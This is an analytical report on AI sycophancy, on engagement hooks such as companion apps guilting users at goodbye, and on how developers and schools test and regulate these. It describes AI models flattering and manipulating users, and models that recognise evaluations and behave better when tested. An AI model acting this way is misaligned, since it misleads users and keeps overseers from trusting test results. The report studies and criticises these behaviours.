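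An assistant can also keep people using it without flattering them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies discouraged the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, never did this.

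They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, then said goodbye. After it replied, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
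|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Complaint at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The first two columns of figures record behaviour, so they are firmer evidence than a stated intention, but they cover only the rest of one session. Curiosity kept participants there after the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write back after all five replies, but enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving.

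The needy and coercive replies are risky for a company because people who saw them were much more inclined to quit. The curiosity hook kept people chatting longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. OpenAI cut back on similar teasers in ChatGPT in March 2026.

A hook shown when users say goodbye adds fewer messages than the table suggests, because most users leave without saying goodbye. Users said goodbye in about 12 per cent of conversations with Flourish and 23 per cent of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the hook adds 3.4 messages each time, the average gain is only 0.4 to 0.8 messages per conversation. A teaser at the end of every answer could add far more.

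In a free year without advertising, these extra messages only add to the developer's computing costs, unless the hook also brings people back on another day. The experiments didn't test whether it does. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, although sessions on them are as long as those on gaming platforms.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined longer use through 391,562 chat messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers used another model to label each message, then compared how long conversations continued after different kinds of message. Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot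 implied that it was sentient. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot told users that their ideas were of grand significance.

These correlations don't show that flirting makes conversations longer, because people who settle in for a long evening with a chatbot may be more likely to flirt with it. The chatbot also tended to follow the user's lead, and was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest shortly after the user did. The 19 users had all come to harm, and many came from a support group, so their logs can't show how a typical Maltese resident would respond. The logs do show that some people treat a general assistant as a companion, so the research on companion apps is somewhat relevant to ChatGPT.

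### Two results that point the other way

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for extra flattery. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax an imaginary person owed, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about two thirds of the decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for around three minutes before deciding.

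One version of the chatbot imitated ChatGPT's usual manner, and 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The other was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77 per cent.

Participants rated the second, more flattering version slightly lower, by 0.07 of a point for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, compared with an average of 65 per cent. The choice had a small real consequence, because the experimenters carried it out for 1 per cent of participants. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect lies between a fall of about 3 percentage points and a rise of about 0.1, so the extra flattery attracted very few of these people, if any.

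Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2, a newer and better model. Using GPT-5.2 raised demand by 5.6 points, almost four times the size of the flattery effect. The more flattering version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, which may be why people found it less useful.

The other contrary result is the only one here that covers what people did once they were no longer being paid. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing the New York Times word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

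Of the Replika group, 14 people (22 per cent) had used the app at all since the trial, and 6 were still using it. Of the word-game group, 40 (62 per cent) had kept playing after the trial, and 26 were still playing. Most of the Replika group dropped the app as soon as the payments stopped, even though De Freitas and colleagues' audit found that 31 per cent of its replies to a goodbye were attempts to keep the user from leaving.

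However, the comparison is between two products rather than two levels of flattery, so it doesn't show whether a less flattering Replika would have kept more or fewer users. Wordle also offers one new puzzle a day, which gives people a good reason to return. Unlike most people who download a companion app, the participants hadn't sought one out. In that respect, they resemble the residents of a country that gives everyone an assistant, many of whom never asked for one.

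### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the versions that each team compared are set side by side.

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproved of the user's conduct | About as supportive as commercial assistants | More flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, with validating language edited out | Instructed to agree and support | More flattering |
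| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as flattering as commercial assistants | Well above commercial assistants | Less flattering, by a little |

People could consistently prefer today's level of flattery to both disapproval and gushing. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test a neutral version, so part of the effect they found may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. The result from Ibrahim and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because their flattering version also beat a neutral one.

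Conlon and Schwardmann's result is less reassuring than it first looks. Suppose people like an assistant less the further its level of support is from their favourite level, in either direction. Participants were almost indifferent between 62 and 77 per cent of arguments on their side, so their favourite would be a little below the midpoint of 69.5. A developer could then please them by making its model somewhat more flattering than it is now. But they may equally have been indifferent because they hardly noticed the difference. Testing a version at around 67 per cent would help distinguish between these explanations.

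The type of task also matters. People bring a quarrel to an assistant partly for comfort, but someone working out a tax bill wants the right figure. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic version scored much higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel recognised, by 0.54 and 0.73 of a standard deviation. The two versions did not differ significantly for practical advice or new perspectives. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for the chatbot more often when a decision was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it was a moral one. Summarising a regulation, as a federal employee might, is probably more like the tasks in their experiment than like seeking help with a quarrel.

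Maltese residents and Indian phone customers will use their assistants both for personal conversations and for other things. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude are for emotional support, advice or companionship. They also cite a survey in which 24 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for their mental health. If flattery brings people back mainly after personal conversations, a developer that averages over all conversations may see almost no benefit from it. A model that adapts to its user could still learn to flatter only in personal conversations, as small models did when researchers trained them on simulated ratings.

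No experiment here separates the effect of the level of flattery from the effect of the task, because the team that used practical tasks was also the one that started from today's level of flattery. A single trial could separate them by giving people blunt, ordinary and gushing versions of an assistant for both a quarrel and a tax question.

The result could also change over time, since people may tire of praise. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no sign of this in three weeks. Participants felt slightly better understood by the AI as the trial went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, although the model remembered nothing between sessions. But in an older trial by Croes and Antheunis, described by Guingrich and Graziano, 118 people had seven short chats over three weeks with a chatbot called Mitsuku and liked it less as time passed. Mitsuku was a much cruder program, so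 people may have grown bored with its answers. Three weeks is also short compared with a year of free use, and the Reddit users who came to recognise ChatGPT's stock praise may have needed longer.

Experience with AI may help people discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from the ordinary chatbot generally moved people away from their initial leaning, and it did so more for those who used AI at least weekly. Less experienced users, whom a national giveaway is meant to reach, held on more to what they already thought. But this finding is about people's decisions. Cheng and colleagues studied the wish to return, and found no personal trait, including earlier use of AI, that significantly changed the effect of flattery on it.

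### Whether developers already supply the level people like

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. None was as one-sided as the experiment's more flattering version, and average one-sidedness has shown no significant trend since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models' flattery to the amount users like.

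The extra flattery won no users in this experiment, so developers lose nothing by leaving it out, at least for practical decisions. They could plainly build more flattering models and haven't released them, but that is weak evidence of restraint, because restraint means giving up something worth having.

It could equally be a sign that the incentive has already shaped the models. If companies adjust their models until users are content, every model will tend to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann did not include a more even-handed assistant, so they could not test whether it would lose users. The experiments on personal problems suggest that it would lose some.

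Or companies may have arrived at similar levels of sycophancy without measuring what users like. Models can pick it up from the example answers in their training data, and many developers use similar data. It would help to compare companies that run a large consumer app, and can therefore test what keeps users, with those that don't.

Which explanation is right makes a difference to the access deals. Suppose a developer chooses a level of flattery *s* to maximise

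*V* × *r*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

where *r*(*s*) is the chance that a user stays, *V* is what that user is then worth, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of flattery in bad publicity, complaints and lawsuits. If flattery costs the developer nothing, the best choice is the level that users like most, however large *V* is. A deal that makes each returning user more valuable then changes nothing, because any further flattery would drive people away.

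If flattery has a cost, the developer provides less of it than users like best, but the gap shrinks as *V*, the value of a returning user, rises. Suppose the chance of a user staying falls with the square of this gap, and each additional point of flattery costs the same. Doubling *V* would then reduce a gap of 8 points to 4. So the deals are more of a worry if developers are currently holding back than if they already give users what they want.

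This reasoning assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but the deals may change who the users are. If newcomers like more flattery than existing users do, the level users like best will rise, and a developer that follows its users' preferences will make its assistant more flattering. None of the experiments shows whether newcomers do, because the participants were paid volunteers from American online panels, most of whom were presumably comfortable with technology. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply in cultures with different social norms, and more than 400 million of the people eligible for these offers live in India.

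### The missing trial

None of these studies gave people a free subscription and waited to see who paid when it ended. *AI Sycophancy: When It's Good, and When It's Not* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) describes an experiment, now under way, that varies how far the assistant shifts its factual answer towards the user's belief and how flattering its tone is. The researchers also ask participants how confident they are at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognise. They plan to measure how much people rely on the advice and how good their decisions are, but not whether they keep using the assistant.

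A trial of renewals would have to be large, because few people pay. Suppose 2 per cent of users would subscribe after a free year with a less flattering assistant, and 2.5 per cent after a year with a more flattering one. A researcher would need nearly 14,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The 32,000 people who had finished Malta's course by November would be barely enough, even if all of them had chosen ChatGPT and agreed to take part.

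University researchers can't easily run an experiment of that size for a year, but a developer can. OpenAI has enough users in India and already runs A/B tests. It would need to keep two versions of the assistant running for a full free year and then count the renewals in each group.

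## What engagement metrics and behaviour tests can see

A developer that counted renewals in such a trial would learn which version kept more subscribers, but not why they stayed. The figures companies collect every day have the same weakness, because a helpful assistant and a habit-forming one can both raise them.

| Measure | What it counts | How a helpful assistant raises it | How a sticky assistant raises it |
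|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly active users | People who use the product at least once in a day or a week | People find more tasks it does well | It gives people a reason to check in again tomorrow |
| Retention | The share of a group still using the product after a set time, such as 30 days | Its earlier answers turned out to be right | People feel attached to it |
| Session length | Time between the first and last message of a visit | People trust it with long jobs | It stretches short jobs or delays a goodbye |
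| Messages per task | Messages the user sends before the job is done | It asks for facts it needs | It holds back part of the answer or changes the subject |
| Thumbs-up rate | The share of rated answers that users approve of | The answer is right and the user can tell | The answer is what the user hoped to hear |
| Side-by-side preference | How often users pick one version's answer over another's | The answer is clearer or more accurate | The answer is more flattering |

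A helpful assistant often shortens sessions and reduces the number of messages per task by getting the answer right the first time. But people also send fewer messages when they give up, so both a rise and a fall in these metrics are ambiguous.

The number of weekly users, which OpenAI often announces, hardly changes when people who already use an assistant every week start using it on more days. If 100 people each use an assistant on two days a week, it has 100 weekly users and an average of about 29 daily users. If a teaser brings each of them back on a third day, the weekly figure is still 100, but the daily figure rises to about 43. The 5 per cent target in OpenAI's memo of October 2025 was for daily users.

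People give an answer a thumbs-up when they read it, usually before they know whether it was right. A side-by-side comparison covers only a single reply, so it doesn't show that one version needs nine messages to finish a job and another needs four.

### Four messages or nine

Suppose a user wants to cancel her gym membership. She thinks she can stop paying at once, but her contract requires a month's notice. One version of an assistant asks for the contract, tells her about the notice period, drafts a cancellation letter and changes its date when she asks, by which point she has sent four messages.

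Another version of the assistant congratulates her on putting herself first, agrees that she can stop paying, and asks how long the gym has been getting her down. When she pastes in the contract, it corrects itself and writes the same letter, which it calls wonderfully assertive. It then mentions a clause that it says gyms hope nobody notices, and asks if she wants to hear about it. She says yes, but the clause turns out not to matter, and by then she has sent nine messages.

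The table gives invented figures for a large number of people with errands like hers.

| Measure | Four-message version | Nine-message version | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per task, counted as engagement | 4 | 9 | Nine |
| Session length | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | Nine |
| Users who return the next day | 20% | 26% | Nine |
| Thumbs-up rate | 84% | 90% | Nine |
| Side-by-side preference | 46% | 54% | Nine |
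| Task solved | 92% | 92% | Neither |
| Users with regrets two weeks later | 6% | 15% | Four |
| Correct first answer when the user is wrong | 88% | 61% | Four |

The version that wasted her time scores better on all the usual metrics. Measuring whether the task was solved doesn't separate the two versions here, because both produced the letter. It helps only when combined with the message count. The four-message version needs 4.3 messages per solved task, and the other needs 9.8.

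Accuracy when the user is wrong distinguishes the two versions best, but only if somebody measures it separately. If one user in ten starts from a false belief, and both versions are right 95 per cent of the time with everyone else, their overall accuracy is 94.3 and 91.6 per cent. The 27-point difference with users who are wrong shrinks to less than 3 points overall, which a developer could easily attribute to noise or accept in exchange for six points of daily return.

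### How researchers build the tests

Behaviour tests examine the model's replies. The simplest test for sycophancy uses two prompts that are identical except for the user's stated view. If a model supports a claim in 80 per cent of cases when the user believes it and in 30 per cent when she rejects it, her opinion has changed the rate of support by 50 percentage points. A third prompt with no stated view shows how often the model supports the claim without that influence. When the question has a known answer, a program can score the replies.

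Questions about personal conduct have no agreed correct answers, so testers compare the assistant's replies with human judgements, such as the Reddit votes that Cheng and colleagues used. Testers can also examine real conversations. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance about spirituality, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. These two subjects were exceptions among those Anthropic examined, but few users could recognise a bad answer on either.

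It is hard to design a sycophancy test that separates sympathy ("I can see why that hurt") from endorsement ("You were right to read her messages"). A careless test penalises both, and training an assistant to do well on it would make the assistant colder but no more honest. *FIGS* (2026), a test for multi-turn conversations, aims to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy.

Longer tests matter because a small weakness can add up. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of dropping a correct answer each time the user objects. A test with one objection will show a rate of 5 per cent, but after ten objections the model will have dropped the correct answer in about 40 per cent of conversations. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under this kind of sustained pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health benchmarks in which adversarial simulated users respond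 to what the model writes.

The clearest test for sticky behaviour is still the one De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps, in which the tester says goodbye and sees how the app replies. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) cites a definition of attention-capturing designs as ones that increase time spent, daily visits or interactions "against the person's will". This helps explain why the test works, because a tester usually has to guess what the user wants, but someone who types "goodnight, I'm off to bed" has stated it. An offer of further help at the end of an ordinary answer is much harder to judge, because some people want it.

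Such tricks are examples of dark patterns, a term designers use for interfaces that steer people against their own interests, such as a hidden opt-out. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to conversation and sorts the cases into five groups. The behaviours it covers include exaggerating agreement, prolonging use, steering people's decisions, extracting private information and obscuring where an answer came from. The paper counts these as dark patterns even if nobody intended the effect, which seems right for systems whose behaviour often emerges from training.

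The best-known benchmark of this kind is DarkBench, which tests for dark patterns including sycophancy and bias towards a company's own brand. It found them in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). That figure doesn't estimate how common they are in everyday use, because people wrote example prompts by hand, a language model helped to produce more, and another model judged the replies (Shi and colleagues). The models tested are also several generations behind those that Maltese residents use now, since Georgetown Law had already listed DarkBench in August 2025. ImpactBench, a later benchmark also described in *AI Watchdog*, simulates adversarial conversations of several turns and tries to measure effects on the person as well as what the model writes.

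### What the developers report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card, which describes its safety tests. Recent examples are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The table covers these cards and three others from Anthropic, and gives the results most relevant to flattery, dependence and users' wellbeing.

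| Model | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Earlier Claude models | Similar on user wellbeing, with some worse replies about suicide and self-harm |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 | Comparable on user wellbeing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Mythos 5 | Mixed, on a set of tests that includes user wellbeing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Opus 5 | Broadly comparable on user wellbeing, and comparable on mental health |
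| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on all six tests for users under 18, one of which is emotional reliance |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google DeepMind) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Slightly worse on tone |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.47 points worse on the tone of its refusals |

All of these compare a model with an earlier one, so a government could use them to see whether an assistant had changed, but not whether it was good enough to begin with. Small changes can also add up without any one looking serious. Google's tone score fell slightly in two consecutive releases, and each time the company judged the overall result satisfactory. Nobody outside Google can add the two falls together, because the company has since changed its evaluations and warns that the new results aren't directly comparable with those in older cards. OpenAI gives a similar warning about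 scores from its earlier cards.

OpenAI's test of emotional reliance is directly relevant to habit-forming behaviour, and to Malta, where residents can join the scheme at 14. But the scores cover only users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, while its rule that the model shouldn't encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" applies at every age. OpenAI also built these tests from difficult real cases, and cautions that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

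Google's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash has no score for sycophancy. "Tone" there means the tone in which the model refuses a request, and a model that refuses politely could still flatter its users. The card does include a test of harmful manipulation, in which people talked to the model one to one. The model showed some ability to influence their beliefs and behaviour, though not enough to reach Google's alert threshold. This test measures what the model could do if someone used it to manipulate people. It gives little evidence of how the model treats a Jio customer who asks what to do about his brother.

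The Fable 5 card also shows that a model and a product can behave differently. Anthropic largely dealt with the worse replies about self-harm by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site. An organisation that uses the same model another way may not get those instructions. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards in its products. This is a sensible way to find faults in the model, but the scores don't describe exactly what people use. A product's instructions could also make an assistant more ingratiating than the model that passed the test.

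### What the tests can miss

Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a real change. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If a model flatters in 2 per cent of its replies, the measured rate will be 6.7 per cent. If the true rate doubles to 4 per cent, the measured rate will rise by only a quarter, to 8.4 per cent. A judge trained on similar data may also have the same bias towards flattery that it is supposed to detect.

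Human judges can miss manipulation or accept it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted faked authority and intrusions on their privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as the way chatbots talk, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or fun. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

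A pass or fail mark also loses information. A test that looks only for the correct verdict would pass both "What a thoughtful plan, though the figures don't add up" and "The figures don't add up". In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) instead scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini on five-point scales, with separate marks for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific a refusal was. *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous measure that treats sycophancy as deference to the user on questions of knowledge. That definition is clear, but a measure built on it might not register gushing praise attached to a correct answer.

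Whether longer conversations make models more sycophantic can depend on the benchmark. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared how models that can interpret images responded to pressure within a single message and over several turns. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were 2.4 times as high over several turns. On the other sets of questions, the longer format lowered the odds. Grok-4.2-Reasoning showed the largest difference of any model, with odds about 41 times as high with a single message. At that ratio, a model that gave in 2 per cent of the time over several turns would give in about 45 per cent of the time with a single message.

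I can't be the case, then, that objections simply wear models down, as in the calculation with ten objections above.

A model may be less swayed by a user's opinion if it has already worked out an answer than if the opinion comes with the question. Whatever the reason, a score from one test format poorly predicts behaviour in another.

Tests written for an average user can also miss behaviour that a model shows only to a few users, such as the gullible ones in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If 2 per cent of a test's prompts come from such users, a model that misleads all of them and no one else still scores 98 per cent.

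### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that it flatters people in 20 per cent of ordinary conversations and in 5 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 40 per cent of test conversations, the measured rate will be 14 per cent, six points below the rate in ordinary use, and the score alone will not show the gap.

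Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly tell when it was in a testing environment, and OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations among the limits of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic goes further by looking inside its models for signs that awareness of a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

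Those audits cover much more than flattery. As cheema complains, Anthropic publishes how often awareness of being tested mattered but gives little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even the frequency is hard to establish. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, that model mentioned being tested more often than recent predecessors had, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

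Real conversations avoid most of this difficulty, so Anthropic's figures on personal guidance are more valuable than many benchmark scores. However, only the developer has such conversations in bulk and can connect them to what users did next, so outside researchers can measure how often an assistant flatters people but can't tell how many of those people came back.

Georgetown Law's August 2025 list of questions covers much of the missing information. The questions include which sycophancy benchmarks a company uses before a release, whether it will publish them, and how it keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction during training. They also include whether companies have studied how longer memory affects sycophancy, engagement and subscriptions. OpenAI has answered some of these questions for one model, in its account of the A/B tests behind the April 2025 release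 of GPT-4o. Nobody has published return rates by model version for the access deals, in Malta or anywhere else.

### A proposal to optimise for wellbeing

If approval and return visits are poor measures of benefit, a developer could try to measure benefit directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. The proposal concerns relationships, hard decisions, habits and other personal matters. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference is still a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up, so the mode would matter more to people in Malta and India than to most federal employees at work.

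Someone who chose it would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing her goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or a growing reliance on it for ordinary decisions.

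Take their example of a user who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. Repeated for weeks, it can keep her from an honest look at her situation, yet no rating of a single reply would ever count against it. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on something better, in rising order of cost:

- Score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's perspective.
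- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward signal.
- Ask users days or weeks later, with their consent, and favour whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

The last option, measuring delayed regret, comes closest to what matters but is the hardest to carry out. The developer does not have to work out which reply in a long conversation did the harm, but somebody has to collect the outcomes over time. OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's manner every few weeks, so the results may describe a version that no longer exists. People may also still misreport their regret. Someone whom an assistant flattered into leaving her job has good reason to tell herself, and a survey, that she was right to go. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and a risk to privacy, but argue that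 developers already optimise for substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.

The main objection is that a developer would have to decide what is good for the user. If a man with a mortgage tells an AI coach that he wants to quit accountancy to paint, the developer has to decide whether his savings or his unhappiness should matter more. His stated goals are only a partial guide, because he may want both security and a different life, and somebody still has to choose which the assistant should defend. A company with hundreds of millions of users would be making that choice for far more people than any therapist or mentor ever has.

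Anderson and colleagues rely on the user's freedom to choose, overrule or leave a mode, and they want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for. They concede that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design still steer people.

The objection is weaker against the proposal as a whole than it first appears, because a developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings has also adopted a view of what is good for people, namely whatever they approve of at that moment, without asking whether they share it. But making the mode optional limits what it can achieve. The people most at risk from a flattering assistant are probably among the least likely to switch on one that argues with them, and many people who get an assistant with their phone plan will never open its settings.

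## Behaviour requirements that public buyers have already written

A public authority can specify how an assistant should behave before anyone uses it, rather than rely on each user to switch on a setting. Authorities in England, Estonia and the United States have done so. Only the English rules are known to mention flattery, and they are guidance for companies that sell to schools. Estonia helped to build a different product. The American rules bind contractors, but the General Services Administration wrote them mainly to protect government data and to keep political bias out of answers.

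### England's standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 as "expectations". On 19 January 2026 it renamed them "standards" and added rules on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

The rules on manipulation cover products for both pupils and teachers. Products should not use "sycophancy and flattery", for which the department gives the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" Suppliers should not design interactions "to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". The rules also exclude unjustified confidence, guilt as a motivator, wording that steers users towards paid options, and advertising mixed in with teaching.

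The department says that a product used by pupils should not change how it responds when a pupil tries to leave, or keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. It should suggest breaks and have time limits by default. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the product should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit, but they have to record why.

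The product should also report to teachers how long each pupil uses it and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. It should flag repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session, and talk about feelings or family, and alert the member of staff responsible for child protection if the pattern is worrying. Teachers would learn that a pupil was sharing personal matters, but not directly what they were. A jump in late-night use counts as a possible sign of distress under these requirements, though it would raise a consumer app's engagement figures.

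Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. A tester could check the rule on goodbyes by sending a product a few hundred farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. The rule on prolonging use is harder to check because it depends on the supplier's purpose. A tester can see that an assistant offers another quiz, but not whether the supplier added the offer to help pupils revise or to raise usage. The rule on flattery is also hard to check because the department gives an example but no definition, and pupils should still be told when their work is good.

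Another of the standards makes the usage reports harder to interpret. Products should not give pupils final answers by default, but should start with hints, add detail gradually, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. If a pupil asks for help with a quadratic equation, an ordinary assistant solves it in one reply. An assistant that follows the standards asks which method she would try, checks her first step and offers a hint, so she may send five messages. A teacher who sees only that she spent longer on her homework can't tell whether the product was helping her learn or needlessly prolonging the session.

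The standards are guidance, and the department sets no penalty for suppliers that fall short. It suggests that schools use the standards to compare products but does not require them to buy only products that comply. For each of the seven older subjects, such as privacy and filtering, the department lists related laws and official codes, several of which bind schools or suppliers regardless of the standards. It lists none for the four subjects it added in January, which include manipulation. A school that wanted a remedy against a flattering product would therefore do best to write the standards into its contract.

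The company that deals directly with the school is responsible for checking that each standard is met, even where only a company further up the supply chain can meet it. A small firm that sells a tutor built on an OpenAI model therefore has to vouch for the model's behaviour. It can change the instructions, filter the answers and test the result, but it has no say in how OpenAI trains the model. The department expects "sufficient testing" of new versions but doesn't set a pass mark or name an outside inspector. It says suppliers should publish records of expert oversight and a protocol for mental health crises, but doesn't ask for published test results on flattery.

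The new rules are less than a year old, and the department published no plan with them for measuring whether products change. It is unclear whether the rules have made any assistant in an English classroom flatter pupils less.

### Estonia's questioning assistant

Estonia's national AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, gives upper secondary schools an assistant that local researchers helped design. Apolitical, a network for public servants, published one of the fullest public accounts of the programme, which it wrote with the help of AI. Between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often to get a quick answer. The programme's organisers thought a ban was unrealistic and wanted a tool that would make students do more of the work themselves.

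The ministry would have preferred a European product. Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, told Schenker for The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* that it had started negotiating with the French developer Mistral, whose product wasn't ready. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Google instead. Both companies had to commit to storing student data in agreed places and not training models on it. OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, and technical support.

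OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu then built the AI Leap app for students on top of ChatGPT. If a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT just writes it. The app keeps its answers brief and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, and the programme continuously tests the app against them and adjusts it where it falls short. According to Apolitical, the app should help students plan, prompt them to catch their own mistakes, ask them to explain their reasoning, reassure them that confusion is part of learning, and suggest ways to practise in a new setting. None of these covers flattery or how the app says goodbye, though the other criteria may.

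Public descriptions of the agreements cover data but not the 19 criteria, so it is uncertain whether Estonia could enforce the criteria against OpenAI. It may not need to, because Estonians help build and test the app and can correct a fault without first proving a breach of contract. A country that only buys subscriptions to the ordinary product has no such control. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation, described the work as "building a plane while it's flying" in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

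The pilot year has a budget of €4 million. The ministry pays half, and private partners, including the telecom company Telia, pay the rest. The pilot covers about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, so the budget is roughly €160 per person, €80 of it from the state. The money presumably also pays for teacher training and research. Apolitical gives no figure for OpenAI's share.

### A tool that students can avoid

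Before students had the app, Visak described the main difficulty in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. He asked why students, who already had a device in their pockets that answered everything, would use a model that "asks you annoying questions instead". Aivo Vaske, an AI expert whom ERR also interviewed, expected students to keep using other models for homework if the state's app didn't directly help with it.

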